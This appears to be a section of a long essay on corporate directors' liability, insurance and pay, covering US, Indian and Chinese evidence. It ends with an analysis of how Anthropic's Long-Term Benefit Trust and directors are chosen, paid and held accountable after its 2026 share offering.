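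For outside directors, the more important change has been in oversight claims, which Delaware lawyers call Caremark claims after a 1996 case. These claims allege that directors in bad faith failed to set up or heed a system for monitoring serious risks. Exculpation does not cover bad faith, and because oversight claims are normally derivative suits, the company generally cannot pay the directors' damages or settlements. If a claim survives dismissal, the directors depend mainly on insurance.

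Before *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholder suits accusing directors of failing to monitor their company rarely survived a motion to dismiss. In that case, a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell Creameries after its ice cream caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and had no procedure requiring managers to report safety problems. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the suit to continue because food safety was central to the company's business and the board had apparently made no effort to monitor it.

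Two years later, a Delaware judge allowed a similar claim against directors of Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft had killed 346 people. The case settled for $237.5 million, nearly ten times what the WorldCom directors had paid personally. Insurers paid the settlement, and Boeing's directors contributed none of their own money.

Meta's shareholders sued Mark Zuckerberg and other current and former directors and officers over the company's handling of users' privacy. The trial began in July 2025, and the defendants settled on the second day for $190 million. The money was payable to Meta, so Meta could not be its source. A controlling shareholder as rich as Zuckerberg is a far more attractive defendant than an outside director.

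These cases give directors much more reason to set up a monitoring system and keep records of using it than to reach the right decision. Suppose a company's safety staff want to delay a product with a 2% chance of serious harm. If the board receives regular safety reports, discusses the warning and then votes to launch, an oversight claim would be difficult to win. A board that never asked for safety reports would be at greater risk of liability, even if the reports would not have changed its decision.

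The usual protections are weaker for directors of failed banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US government agency, can sue them for gross negligence, and exculpation under state law does not block the claim. In January 2025 it sued six former officers and eleven former directors of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, for billions of dollars.

D&O policies for banks once excluded suits by regulators such as the FDIC. After First Republic Bank of Dallas failed, its insurer used this exclusion to avoid paying on a $15 million policy. The FDIC case settled for $23 million, and only $1 million of that came from insurance, according to press reports that Black and colleagues cite. Outside directors were among those who paid out of their own pockets.

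Some insurers have started to exclude risks from artificial intelligence. In 2025, the US insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an exclusion for D&O and other liability policies that covers claims arising from almost any use of AI. If a company accepted this exclusion and later faced an oversight claim over an AI system, its directors could lose the insurance they would need most. The effect would be greatest at a company whose main product is AI.

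Lacking insurance does not always make directors worse off, however. D&O policies have traditionally excluded pollution, and many lawyers expected a flood of pollution suits against directors that never came. William Knepper and Dan Bailey, whom Black and colleagues quote, suggest this may be because plaintiffs had no insurance money to pursue. An AI exclusion could likewise reduce the number of lawsuits while making each one riskier for directors, especially wealthy ones.

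### Whether it makes sense for directors to pay so little

Black and colleagues do not think anyone would design this system. They call it "deterrence by occasional lightning strike", because a director's chance of paying depends on whether the company sold securities, went bankrupt and bought too little insurance. In a companion paper on policy, they nevertheless argue that it is probably sensible for outside directors to pay so little.

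One argument against greater liability is that it would make boards too cautious. A director with few shares gains little when a risky project succeeds but could lose a great deal if it fails and shareholders sue. Directors in this position might reject good projects, or spend their limited time building a paper record to defend their decisions. The argument is strongest for directors without equity, who get no share of the gain.

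Greater liability could also drive away good candidates, particularly wealthy ones, who have the most to lose in court but can also most easily afford to resign when management ignores them. Companies could offer higher fees to make up for the risk. But a well-paid director has more reason to keep the seat by staying quiet, which was Elson's complaint about large cash fees.

Critics reply that directors who will almost certainly never pay have little reason to be careful. The economist Achim Wambach objected instead that the lack of payments might show that the legal threat already works, since nobody has to pay a penalty that deters everyone. Black and colleagues doubt this, because the conditions for paying have so little to do with how careful a director was. They think directors do a good job largely for other reasons, including their shares, reputations, professional standards and the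 nuisance of being sued.

For directors without equity, the argument depends on incentives other than shares. Reputation has clear effects after serious accounting failures but much weaker ones elsewhere, so the nuisance of a lawsuit matters more. Black and colleagues consider the main threats from litigation to be lost time, aggravation and possible damage to a director's reputation.

A rough calculation supports them. From 1991 to 2004, investors filed about 230 federal securities class actions a year. If 19% named outside directors, outside directors at about 44 companies became defendants each year, or 0.9% of the 5,000 companies assumed earlier. If a lawsuit takes 200 hours of a director's time, worth $1,000 an hour, the expected cost is about $1,800 a year. That is roughly thirty times the expected out-of-pocket payment, but still less than two hours' pay. The estimate leaves out stress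 and bad publicity, which may matter more to a prominent person than the lost time.

This kind of punishment is also poorly targeted. It starts when the suit begins, before a judge has considered whether the director did anything wrong. A careful director and a negligent one on the same board may spend the same months with lawyers and appear in the same news stories. Most cases then settle without any admission of fault, so other companies learn little about which directors to avoid.

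## What happens when directors' liability or pay is changed

Directors almost never pay damages themselves. A change in liability law may still affect them, because a lawsuit takes up time and causes trouble even for insured directors, as *Director Liability Protection, Earnings Management, and Audit Pricing* (2015) argues.

It is hard to learn how liability affects directors by comparing well-protected directors with poorly protected ones, because companies choose their own insurance and charter clauses, and those that expect trouble may choose more protection. Natural experiments, in which a court or legislature changes the rules for some companies or directors but not others, give better evidence. Researchers subtract the change in one group from the change in the other, which removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession.

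Pay offers fewer natural experiments, because companies usually set it themselves. Researchers can vary it in a laboratory, however.

### Why liability can improve care or empty the board

Greater liability gives directors a reason to be careful and a reason to leave. Which reason is stronger depends partly on how well courts can tell careful directors from careless ones.

Suppose a court judgment would cost a director $2 million. A careless director has a 3% chance of such a judgment each year, and a careful one has a 1% chance. Being careful reduces the director's expected loss by $40,000 a year, from $60,000 to $20,000. Someone who values the seat at $50,000 a year, after allowing for the time it takes, would be careful and stay.

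If courts are bad at recognizing care, a careful director's chance of being held liable might be 2.8%. Being careful would then reduce the expected loss by only $4,000 a year, to $56,000, so the same person would leave the board. A larger penalty would increase both amounts, so it would not solve the problem.

The directors who leave may also be the ones a company most wants to keep, because respected professionals have more reputation to lose in a lawsuit. Directors who rarely read the board papers may stay because they don't notice the risk.

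### Better-qualified recruits after a 1999 court ruling

In July 1999, the federal appeals court for nine western states, including California, made it much harder for investors to bring class actions over misleading accounts. In a case against the computer maker Silicon Graphics, it ruled that a 1995 law required investors to set out specific facts strongly suggesting that the defendants had been deliberately reckless. Other appeals courts had read the law less strictly. Between the first and second halves of 1999, new class actions fell by 43% in the western states and rose by an average of 14% elsewhere.

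In *Director Liability Protection and the Quality of Independent Directors*, Masulis, Shen and Zou (2024) used this ruling to test whether lower legal risk attracts better directors. They compared 242 companies based in the nine states with 273 similar companies elsewhere, using up to 2,312 appointments of independent directors from 1996 to 2002. They scored each new director by giving one point for each of ten qualifications, including a senior executive job at another company, more than two board seats, an MBA and a background in finance.

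The simple comparison showed no significant improvement among new directors as a whole. It did show some improvement among newcomers, who were not already directors or senior executives of a public company and so had not been exposed to class actions. Their average score rose by 0.160 in the western states and 0.018 elsewhere, an estimated effect of 0.142. After Masulis and colleagues accounted for other differences, the estimated improvement was about 28% of the average score. The effect was stronger at companies more likely to be sued and at those with few potential directors nearby.

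To keep enough data, the researchers included every new director in the comparison but set the score to zero for anyone who was not a newcomer. The average could therefore have risen because companies appointed more newcomers, even if the newcomers were no better qualified than before. The score also measures experience and education rather than vigilance, so a former chief executive with an MBA could score well and still be a very passive director.

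Lower legal risk did not seem to help companies keep the good directors they already had. Masulis and colleagues examined 1,461 voluntary departures and found little sign that the ruling had changed who left. They suggest that sitting directors know the company and its managers well, so the risk of a lawsuit is only one of many things they consider. These directors had also already accepted that risk.

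An earlier version of this research, *Director Liability Protection and the Quality of Outside Directors*, studied state laws that require shareholders to ask the board to sue before they file a derivative suit. New directors were also more experienced after states passed these laws, which makes it less likely that the later result reflects something peculiar to California in 1999. The earlier version also found limited evidence that fewer directors left voluntarily.

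### Weaker liability and worse accounts

The 1999 ruling also seems to have made companies less careful. One study reviewed by Masulis and colleagues found that restatements increased at companies in the western states, compared with similar companies elsewhere. Another found that managers there more often altered real business decisions to reach an earnings target. The better-qualified newcomers were associated with higher profits only at companies where institutional investors monitored them, which suggests that good qualifications do not fully replace outside pressure.

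A second test comes from Nevada, which in 2001 freed directors and officers from paying damages unless they had committed intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. The protection extended to disloyalty, which Delaware's exculpation clauses do not cover. It applied to every company incorporated in Nevada and required no shareholder vote.

Donelson and Yust (2014), in *Litigation Risk and Agency Costs*, compared Nevada companies with others before and after Nevada reduced directors' legal liability. The Nevada companies lost value, performed worse and issued more restatements to correct errors. Their chief executives' pay also became less closely tied to performance. Value fell most at companies whose investors already had little protection.

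Eldar (2017), in *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value*, disputes that the Nevada law reduced company value. About two-thirds of the Nevada companies in his sample had already adopted a similar exemption in their charters, so the new law changed little for them. Donelson and Yust's test of company value covered only 132 companies and left out any that had moved into or out of Nevada. When Eldar added those companies, bringing the total to 204, the estimated loss was small and no longer statistically significant. He also found no fall in the share prices of 106 Nevada companies around the time the law passed.

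Eldar's results don't show that the law was harmless, because many Nevada companies are tiny and their shares trade rarely, which makes small effects hard to detect. He also argues that lighter liability may suit such companies, because lawsuits and takeover fights cost them more than they gain from the discipline they impose. When Warrantech moved from Delaware to Nevada, it told shareholders that the greater protection would help it attract and keep qualified directors.

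The increase in restatements has more support, but its cause is uncertain. Barzuza and Smith (2014), in *What Happens in Nevada*, found that companies incorporated in Nevada were 30–40% more likely than others to have to restate their accounts. Much of this difference seems to arise because error-prone companies choose Nevada. They tried to isolate the law's effect by using the location of a company's headquarters to predict whether it would incorporate there. They found some evidence that the law made accounting riskier, but it was statistically significant at the 5% level in only one version of the test.

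Nevada's law and the 1999 ruling both protected executives as well as outside directors. Executives may have caused most of the extra errors, so neither change isolates the effect of protecting outside directors.

In 2017 Delaware's Supreme Court increased directors' own exposure to lawsuits by making it easier for shareholders to challenge stock awards that directors had granted themselves. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Litigation Risk and the Independent Director Labor Market* (2019) reports that some companies responded by changing the membership of the committee that sets pay, apparently to improve oversight. Others cut directors' pay, or their directors traded less in the company's shares, since pay and trading could both provoke lawsuits. Company values fell. Because studies of reduced liability had also found losses, the post suggests that liability had been close to its best level before the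 ruling. But investors may just dislike uncertainty about how courts will apply a new rule.

American law is moving toward less liability. According to *Nevada v. Delaware* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026), Texas now lets companies adopt Nevada's protection from liability, and Nevada has extended that protection to controlling shareholders.

### India makes independent directors liable

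India and China have both made independent directors more liable. Few independent directors in either country receive stock, so they resemble directors without equity more closely than most American directors do.

Before 2014, Indian company law held only managers responsible for a company's offenses. The Companies Act of 2013 made independent directors liable for wrongdoing that they knew about through the board and consented to, or that happened because they had not acted diligently. Liability for fraud was in effect unlimited, and the act barred companies from indemnifying independent directors for it. D&O insurance was rare in India, and policies typically excluded fraud and deliberate misconduct. In later cases, courts froze the personal assets of directors and rejected the directors' defense that they had no part in daily operations.

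Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen (2021), in *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors*, studied companies on India's main stock exchange from 2009 to 2016. They compared independent directors with inside directors, whose liability had not changed.

The share of independent directors who left their boards rose from 10.2% to 13.9% in the year the law took effect. Most of the extra departures were resignations in the first six months. After accounting for other differences, the departure rate for independent directors was 3.0 percentage points higher in the two years after the change than before it. The increase for inside directors was 0.8 points and was not statistically significant. People who gave up all their independent directorships were also less likely than before to join another board the next year.

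The departures were concentrated where the legal risk was higher. Compared with other independent directors, those at companies that had broken stock exchange rules were 3.7 percentage points more likely to leave after the law changed, and those in highly corrupt industries were 3.4 percentage points more likely. Directors also left more often when the company's business was hard to monitor, for example because it spent heavily on research or had operations in several states.

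The law seems to have driven away good and bad directors alike:

- Directors with a degree in accounting, finance or law had been less likely than others to leave before the change, but became more likely to leave afterwards. So did professors. For directors with a doctorate, the chance of leaving rose by 6.7 points.
- Directors who had missed at least a quarter of the previous year's meetings were 5.8 points more likely to leave after the change.
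- Those who stayed attended more meetings. Their attendance was about 6 points above its level at the start of the study, compared with about 2.5 points in the two years before the change.

Investors appear to have disliked the result. Share prices fell by an average of 0.59% around the day the law passed, although other news that day could have affected them. A later test is more convincing because it used events that fell on different dates at different companies. Before the change, replacing one independent director with another had almost no effect on a company's share price. Afterwards, it lowered the price by 1.15%, though the difference was only weakly significant. The new directors had qualifications similar to those of earlier recruits, so investors may have valued qualities that do not appear on a CV, or may have taken a resignation as a sign of hidden trouble.

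The main weakness is that India changed several rules for independent directors at once. New rules limited how many boards they could join and how long they could serve, required annual reviews of their performance, banned stock options for them and required companies to appoint at least one woman to the board. Departures still rose when Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen left out the directors and companies that these rules affected most directly.

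The departure rate may also have been trending upward already, since it had risen from 6.1% to 10.2% over the previous four years. Some directors may have left during those years because they expected the law, which Parliament had considered for several years. The rate fell to 8.6% the year after the law took effect, so the effect looks more like a one-time rise in departures than a lasting one.

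### The Kangmei judgment in China

In November 2021, a court in Guangzhou held five independent directors of Kangmei Pharmaceutical liable for a fraud led by its chairman. Kangmei had overstated its cash by as much as 88.7 billion yuan. Lin (2026), in *Corporate Scandals and Law Reforms in China*, reports that the court awarded 2.46 billion yuan (about $385 million) to 52,037 investors. The chairman, five other people and the auditor were liable for the full amount. Thirteen other directors, supervisors and executives were liable for 5%, 10% or 20% of it, depending on their fault.

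Even 5% came to about 123 million yuan. Caixin's *Time to Overhaul the Independent Director System* (2021) put the exposure of each of the five independent directors at more than 100 million yuan ($15.7 million), far more than the roughly $2 million that each WorldCom director paid. But the Kangmei directors probably didn't have to pay this much. Kangmei repaid its creditors in full through a court-supervised reorganization plan, and Caixin's *Kangmei Investors Collect $364 Million in First Class-Action Judgment* (2022) reports that investors received their compensation through the same plan. This should have left investors with nothing more to collect from the directors.

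Other independent directors could not have known this when they read about the judgment. SHINE's *High liability vs low benefit* described an exodus from Chinese boards and noted that independent directors own no shares in their companies. Liao's *Outside Directors of Chinese Firms Are Getting Hard to Find* (2021) reported that companies were struggling to replace those who left because the risks of the job outweighed the pay.

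In *中国特色证券特别代表人诉讼的溢出效应*, Li, Zhang and Shi (2022) studied how the judgment affected other companies. They counted the resignations and votes that followed and compared them with those from the same months a year earlier.

| | After the judgment | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary resignations, first month | 64 | 43 |
| Resignations that rules required, first month | 18 | 11 |
| Votes against a proposal, to the end of March | 31 | 7 |
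| Directors "unable to express an opinion" | 29 | 0 |
| Abstentions | 9 | 7 |
| Reservations and other objections | 7 | 4 |

The exodus was fairly small, with 64 voluntary resignations in a market of more than 3,000 companies. The judgment may not have caused the 49% rise in voluntary resignations, because required resignations rose even more, by 64%. Directors must resign when they reach the six-year limit, for example, or if they hold certain government posts, so the judgment could hardly have caused that rise.

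Li and colleagues have better evidence on where the resignations happened. Voluntary resignations were more likely at companies that regulators had recently punished or questioned, and at companies with weak internal controls. Required resignations showed no such pattern. But directors have good reason to leave troubled companies at any time, and this test covered only the month after the judgment, so it cannot show whether directors were leaving those companies just as quickly before.

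The change in voting was much larger. Votes other than approval rose from 18 to 76, and were again more common at companies with recent penalties and weak controls. These numbers are small, and a few disputes could account for many of the votes, because several directors may object to several proposals at the same meeting. Half of the increase came from directors who said they were unable to express an opinion. A director may vote this way as an honest warning that management has withheld information, but it is also an easy way to avoid blame.

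### Objecting first and leaving afterwards

Before Kangmei, a new Chinese securities law that took effect in March 2020 had already raised penalties to 17 times their previous level for directors of companies that misreport their accounts. According to *Exodus* (Beneish, Lu and colleagues, 2022), for the job to still be worthwhile, the fee must be larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, ignoring the value of the director's time.

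If a director's fee is 100,000 yuan a year and the penalty is 500,000 yuan, the seat is worth keeping as long as the yearly chance of a penalty is below 20%. If the penalty rises to 8.5 million yuan and the fee stays the same, the limit falls to about 1.2%. Few outsiders who see a company's accounts several times a year could be sure the risk is that low.

As this rule implies, Beneish and colleagues found that directors resigned more often after the law changed, particularly at companies that were more likely to misreport and at those that paid their directors less. Before the change, directors of companies with D&O insurance were less likely to resign than directors of companies without it, but afterwards they were more likely to. Beneish and colleagues think the riskiest companies had been the most likely to buy insurance.

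They also found that resigning directors had often dissented first, mainly because they could not establish whether the accounts were reliable. The same director therefore sometimes took more care and then left. The director looks more closely, finds that management won't provide the evidence, objects and then resigns. This warns investors but also removes a careful director from the board.

Higher penalties do not give directors more power to obtain evidence. In *公司法下的董事二元义务厘清与责任限制*, a legal analysis of directors' duties, Miao (2026) argues that Chinese directors' main difficulty is standing up to controlling shareholders, and that heavier duties and liabilities alone cannot solve it. An analyst quoted by SHINE says major shareholders also nominate most candidates for independent directorships.

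Support from outside the board may work better. In *Governance by One-Lot Shares*, Cao, Xuan and colleagues studied a Chinese pilot program in which a quasi-official investor bought a very small number of shares in some companies. Those companies had more dissenting votes from independent directors, less earnings management (adjusting results to look better) and less diversion of company assets to insiders than companies outside the pilot. Without threatening independent directors with new penalties, the program gave them an allied shareholder who could ask awkward questions in public.

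The evidence that liability drives directors away is stronger than the evidence that it makes them more careful. Departures rose in India and probably in China, and American newcomers seem to have become more willing to join boards when the risk of lawsuits fell. The evidence of greater care is mostly better attendance in India and a few dozen dissenting votes in China. Restatements increased when liability fell in the western United States and Nevada, but those changes affected executives too. No study here shows that greater liability led independent directors to prevent more accounting failures.

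Lower liability is not necessarily better. India's law pushed out some directors who rarely came to meetings, and a board may be better off without them. But the law would have been more useful if it had clearly protected directors who did the work, because even they have reason to leave when courts freeze the assets of people who had no part in daily operations.

### Directors paid in stock

Pay in stock may affect how honestly directors want the company to report its value. Magilke, Mayhew and Pike tested this in *Are Independent Audit Committee Members Objective?* (2009). They created experimental markets in which students played the members of an audit committee, and they varied how the members earned their money:

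- Some received no stock-based pay.
- Some received pay linked to current shareholders, who benefit if the accounts make the company look valuable before they sell.
- Some received pay linked to future shareholders, who benefit if the accounts make the company look less valuable before they buy.

Students whose pay was linked to current shareholders preferred aggressive reporting, which makes results look better than they are. Those whose pay was linked to future shareholders preferred overly conservative reporting. Students without stock-based pay were the most objective.

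This is the most direct evidence that holding no equity can make an overseer better at part of the job. The researchers set the pay themselves, so the result can't be due to certain kinds of companies choosing certain kinds of pay. The bias also reversed when the stock incentive did, which is hard to explain by anything other than the pay.

But the students were not experienced directors, and they had no careers to protect or legal duties to investors. The experiment measured which report they preferred, but didn't test how hard they would work to find problems in the accounts, which is where a director without equity might do worse.

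Archambeault, DeZoort and Hermanson found a similar pattern in real companies in *Audit Committee Incentive Compensation and Accounting Restatements* (2008). They compared companies that had restated their accounts with similar companies that had not. Restatements were more common where audit committee members received more of their pay in stock options. Options may be a particularly strong temptation because they limit the holder's loss if the share price falls.

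The laboratory and field results agree, which makes it more plausible that stock affects directors' judgment. The field result alone would be weak evidence, because companies that pay directors in options may also differ in other ways. Fast-growing companies, for example, tend to use more options, and they may also have more complicated accounts and face more pressure to meet investors' expectations. They might restate their accounts just as often if they paid directors in cash.

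Stock seems more useful when directors have to remove an underperforming chief executive. In *Director Ownership, Corporate Performance, and Management Turnover* (1999), Bhagat, Carey and Elson found that poorly performing companies were more likely to dismiss their chief executive if their outside directors' shares were worth more. Directors with larger holdings also tended to serve at better-performing companies. This supports Elson's earlier complaint about passive boards.

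A correlation between directors' shareholdings and how active they are does not show that giving shares to a passive director would make that director active. Directors with large holdings may have bought the shares because they already intended to take an interest in the company, or they may represent a major investor. They may also have more power than other directors to force out a chief executive. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a rule that changed only some directors' shareholdings.

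India's ban on stock options for independent directors does not provide such a test, because few of them had received options before and the ban was introduced alongside the new liability law.

These findings can be reconciled because a director with stock benefits from whatever raises the share price. Replacing a failing chief executive can raise it, and so can misleadingly favorable accounts, at least until someone discovers the truth. A director without stock has less reason to replace the chief executive or to allow such accounts.

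### Flat fees and payment for meetings

A company can tie part of a director's pay to something the director does, rather than paying only a flat annual fee. In *Do Directors Perform for Pay?* (2008), Adams and Ferreira found that directors were less likely to have attendance problems at companies that paid more for each board meeting. The typical payment was about $1,000, a small amount for most directors of large companies. Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen note that even small increases in meeting fees seem to improve attendance.

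One possible reason is that directors see a payment for attending as a sign that the company tracks attendance. But companies choose their meeting fees, and a board that cares about attendance might use both fees and social pressure. In India, meeting fees rose at about the same time as liability, and the new law also required independent directors to try to attend every meeting. Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen therefore could not tell how much of the improvement in attendance came from fear of liability.

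The size of the fee matters more for whether directors stay. Among India's 200 largest companies, the only ones with pay data, departures after the law changed were concentrated at those that paid directors less. Directors who earned less than their colleagues on the same board were also more likely to leave, which differences between companies can't explain. But directors on audit and pay committees earned more in meeting fees, so the better-paid directors may have stayed because they were more involved.

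A flat fee can compensate a director for legal risk without giving the director much reason to reduce that risk. Suppose a director receives $150,000 a year and faces a 1% yearly chance of losing $2 million. Another $20,000 a year would cover the expected loss and might persuade the director to stay. But the director would receive the extra money whether or not they read the safety reports. If reading them cut the chance of liability from 1% to 0.5%, the director's expected loss would fall by $10,000 a year, with or without the higher fee.

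Paying $1,000 for each of seven meetings would give the director a reason to attend, but not to object once there. Nobody in these studies tried paying directors for the quality of their questions. A company would struggle to do so fairly because it would rely mainly on accounts from the chief executive and fellow directors, who are also the people most likely to be annoyed by a good question.

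## The trustees and nonprofit directors of Anthropic and OpenAI

Very few people have overseen a company as valuable as Anthropic or OpenAI without owning its stock, so there are no statistics on what motivates them. But we can work out what each of them could gain or lose, who decides whether they keep their seats and who could sue them. OpenAI's board has also been through a crisis that tested such incentives.

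### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, Anthropic (2026) announced, for a total of about $93.5 billion. The shares gave them a claim on the company's profits but almost no control over it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October, describes five classes of stock:

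| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | One per share, but no more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
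| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The trust can elect and remove four of the seven directors. The founders' share decides the election of the other three and anything else put to a general vote. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), issuing new stock cannot dilute the founders' share. It disappears only after the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

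Anthropic's directors answer to the trustees or the founders, and other shareholders cannot remove a director unless one of those groups agrees. At most large companies, shareholders can threaten a director's seat by withholding votes, as they did after the backdating scandal. At Anthropic, a large protest vote would embarrass a director but could not decide the election as long as the founders voted together.

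Shareholders may not gain much power when the founders' share disappears. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, explains that the board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Staggered terms keep most directors off the ballot in a proxy contest.

Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and is exempt from some requirements, including the one that independent directors nominate board candidates. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, on the nominating committee.

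### The directors whom the trust elects

The trust's directors in October 2026 were Reed Hastings, the billionaire co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trustees who elect these directors are banned from owning Anthropic's stock, but the ban does not stop Anthropic from paying the directors in shares, as most large companies do.

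Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee. Few companies have directors so clearly responsible for safety, which could strengthen the effect of reputation. After restatements, audit committee members lost more board seats than their colleagues, probably because observers knew whom to blame. If one of Anthropic's models caused a disaster, observers would similarly know which directors were responsible for safety. Narasimhan probably has more to lose from such a disaster than from any change in his director's pay, since his main job also depends on his reputation for judging risks to the public.

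The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026. The trust's directors had first become a majority in April, when Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the trust had still not replaced Kreps on October 7. The trust therefore lacked a working majority for more than four months, because its directors held only three of the six occupied seats and the chief executive could break a tie under the charter then in force.

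The trustees lost no money by leaving the seat empty, and shareholders could not vote them out over it. Still, the vacancy is weak evidence of neglect, because the trustees may have wanted to search carefully, and few people have the right experience and no conflicting interest in another AI company.

### How trustees get and keep their seats

The trust has five seats and had four trustees in late October. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October 2026.

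Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the short terms let trustees reassess one another often. The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views, but the trustees make the final choice.

An Anthropic trustee who wants to stay therefore needs the support of the other trustees every year. The others can replace someone who does no work, but each trustee also has a reason not to annoy the rest. Chinese directors who could still hope for reappointment dissented less often than those in their final term. The effect on Anthropic's trustees depends on what their colleagues value, because short terms encourage awkward questions if the other trustees admire them.

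Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, says in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the founders' role could either help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Since trustees choose their successors, the founders' preferences may last for some time.

Trustees may also hope for a job at the company. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). His move shows the remaining trustees that a senior job at Anthropic is possible, though it does not show that he was lenient as a trustee. The trustees' directors supervise the executives who could offer such a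 job. The ban on equity does not reduce this incentive, because a trustee who owns no shares while serving can still expect to receive some later as an executive.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of Anthropic's original trustees, left the trust in 2024 and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. The prospect of such a post could motivate a trustee to build a reputation for independence from Anthropic. However, one appointment does not show that there is a market for former trustees, and Christiano was already well known for his research.

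### What a trustee stands to gain or lose

Anthropic states that its trustees receive compensation only for their service. An ordinary fee would give trustees with senior jobs or substantial savings little reason to work harder. A very large fee would give a trustee more reason to avoid upsetting whoever controlled the seat, which is the problem Elson saw in directors' cash fees.

Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offering price. If a delayed product led to a 10% fall in the share price, each founder would lose about $2 billion on paper. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but the part they plan to keep would still lose about $400 million. A trustee would lose nothing, and so has no financial reason to resist the delay.

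Trustees who run nonprofits could have an indirect interest in the share price, though. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price, into a fund that will donate to charities, among other things. The founders' pledges are worth more than $110 billion. If a trustee's organization hoped for some of this money, the trustee would have a reason to stay on good terms with the company and to want its shares to do well. This could affect Shah or Fontaine only if their organizations seek such grants. A rule against accepting grants might prevent this conflict, which a rule against owning shares would not do.

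Serving on the trust is unlikely to affect Bernanke's professional standing much unless something goes badly and visibly wrong. In Holmstrom's model, observers learn little from one more year of work by someone with a long record, so he would gain little from a quiet year of careful work. Stubbs gave a motive unrelated to his career, telling Kahn's magazine in a statement that "as a grandfather" he wanted AI to benefit humanity in the long term. Such statements are easy to make, but he has a Harvard professorship and does not seem to need the post.

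### What the trustees can do

The trustees cannot order Anthropic to delay a product. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the registration statement explicitly denies them authority over daily management and strategy. They can advise the company's leaders and elect or remove directors, who can vote for a delay.

The trustees also need to know that there is a problem. According to loops, Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Under the terms described in 2023, the company must also give the trustees information and resources, but may withhold them for purposes such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. Like outside directors, the trustees depend heavily on management for information. They are also one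 step further from daily operations, since they rely on directors who themselves depend on management.

Outsiders see even less of the trustees' work than of a board's. The public learns whom the trustees appoint, but not whom they reject or what advice they give. Trustees could therefore earn a good reputation by appointing famous people, whether or not those people ask difficult questions in meetings.

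Other groups can sometimes overrule the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the registration statement as allowing the founders to overrule it with the support of employees, who vote through their Class E shares. Many employees also own ordinary stock, so their expectations about its price may partly influence their votes. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company for the foreseeable future and the trust to take over only after enough of them leave.

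Until shortly before the offering, outsiders could not read the rules binding the trustees. On October 7, loops noted that neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public, and urged Anthropic to publish both. Because the company's charter allowed the trust's special stock to be converted into ordinary shares only with the trust's consent, loops inferred that any way to dissolve the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement. On October 22, four days before the registration statement appeared, Theo Francis of The Wall Street Journal also described the trust's terms as undisclosed. Bilanz published his article in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

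This secrecy weakened the reputational incentive. If observers do not know what trustees are allowed to do, they cannot tell whether trustees who did nothing were negligent or powerless.

### Anthropic's case and its critics'

Anthropic explains that it created the trust because the legal form of a public benefit corporation allows directors to balance public interests against profit, but does not make them accountable to anyone except stockholders or give them an incentive to consider the public. Directors who depend on the trust for their seats are supposed to have that incentive.

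The argument holds for the directors, since trustees who want them to take safety seriously can appoint people who do and remove those who don't. But it doesn't explain the trustees' own incentives. They answer mainly to one another, and nothing in the arrangement rewards a trustee for a good appointment or penalizes one for a bad one. Frazier called the choice of five people for this job "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

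The founders' 50.1% is partly a safeguard against outside investors, who might want faster returns. Anthropic described the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Reuters. In its filing, Anthropic also gives flexibility as a reason for planning what would happen if the trust's special stock ceased to exist. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions in that case.

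Mowshowitz objects that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". None of the four current trustees has a background mainly in AI safety. However, Fontaine works on national security, and Stubbs advises the US government on defense and technology as a member of JASON, a group of scientists. A trustee without technical expertise can still select a good director, but may find it harder to tell whether that director is asking the right questions.

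### How the law protects Anthropic's directors

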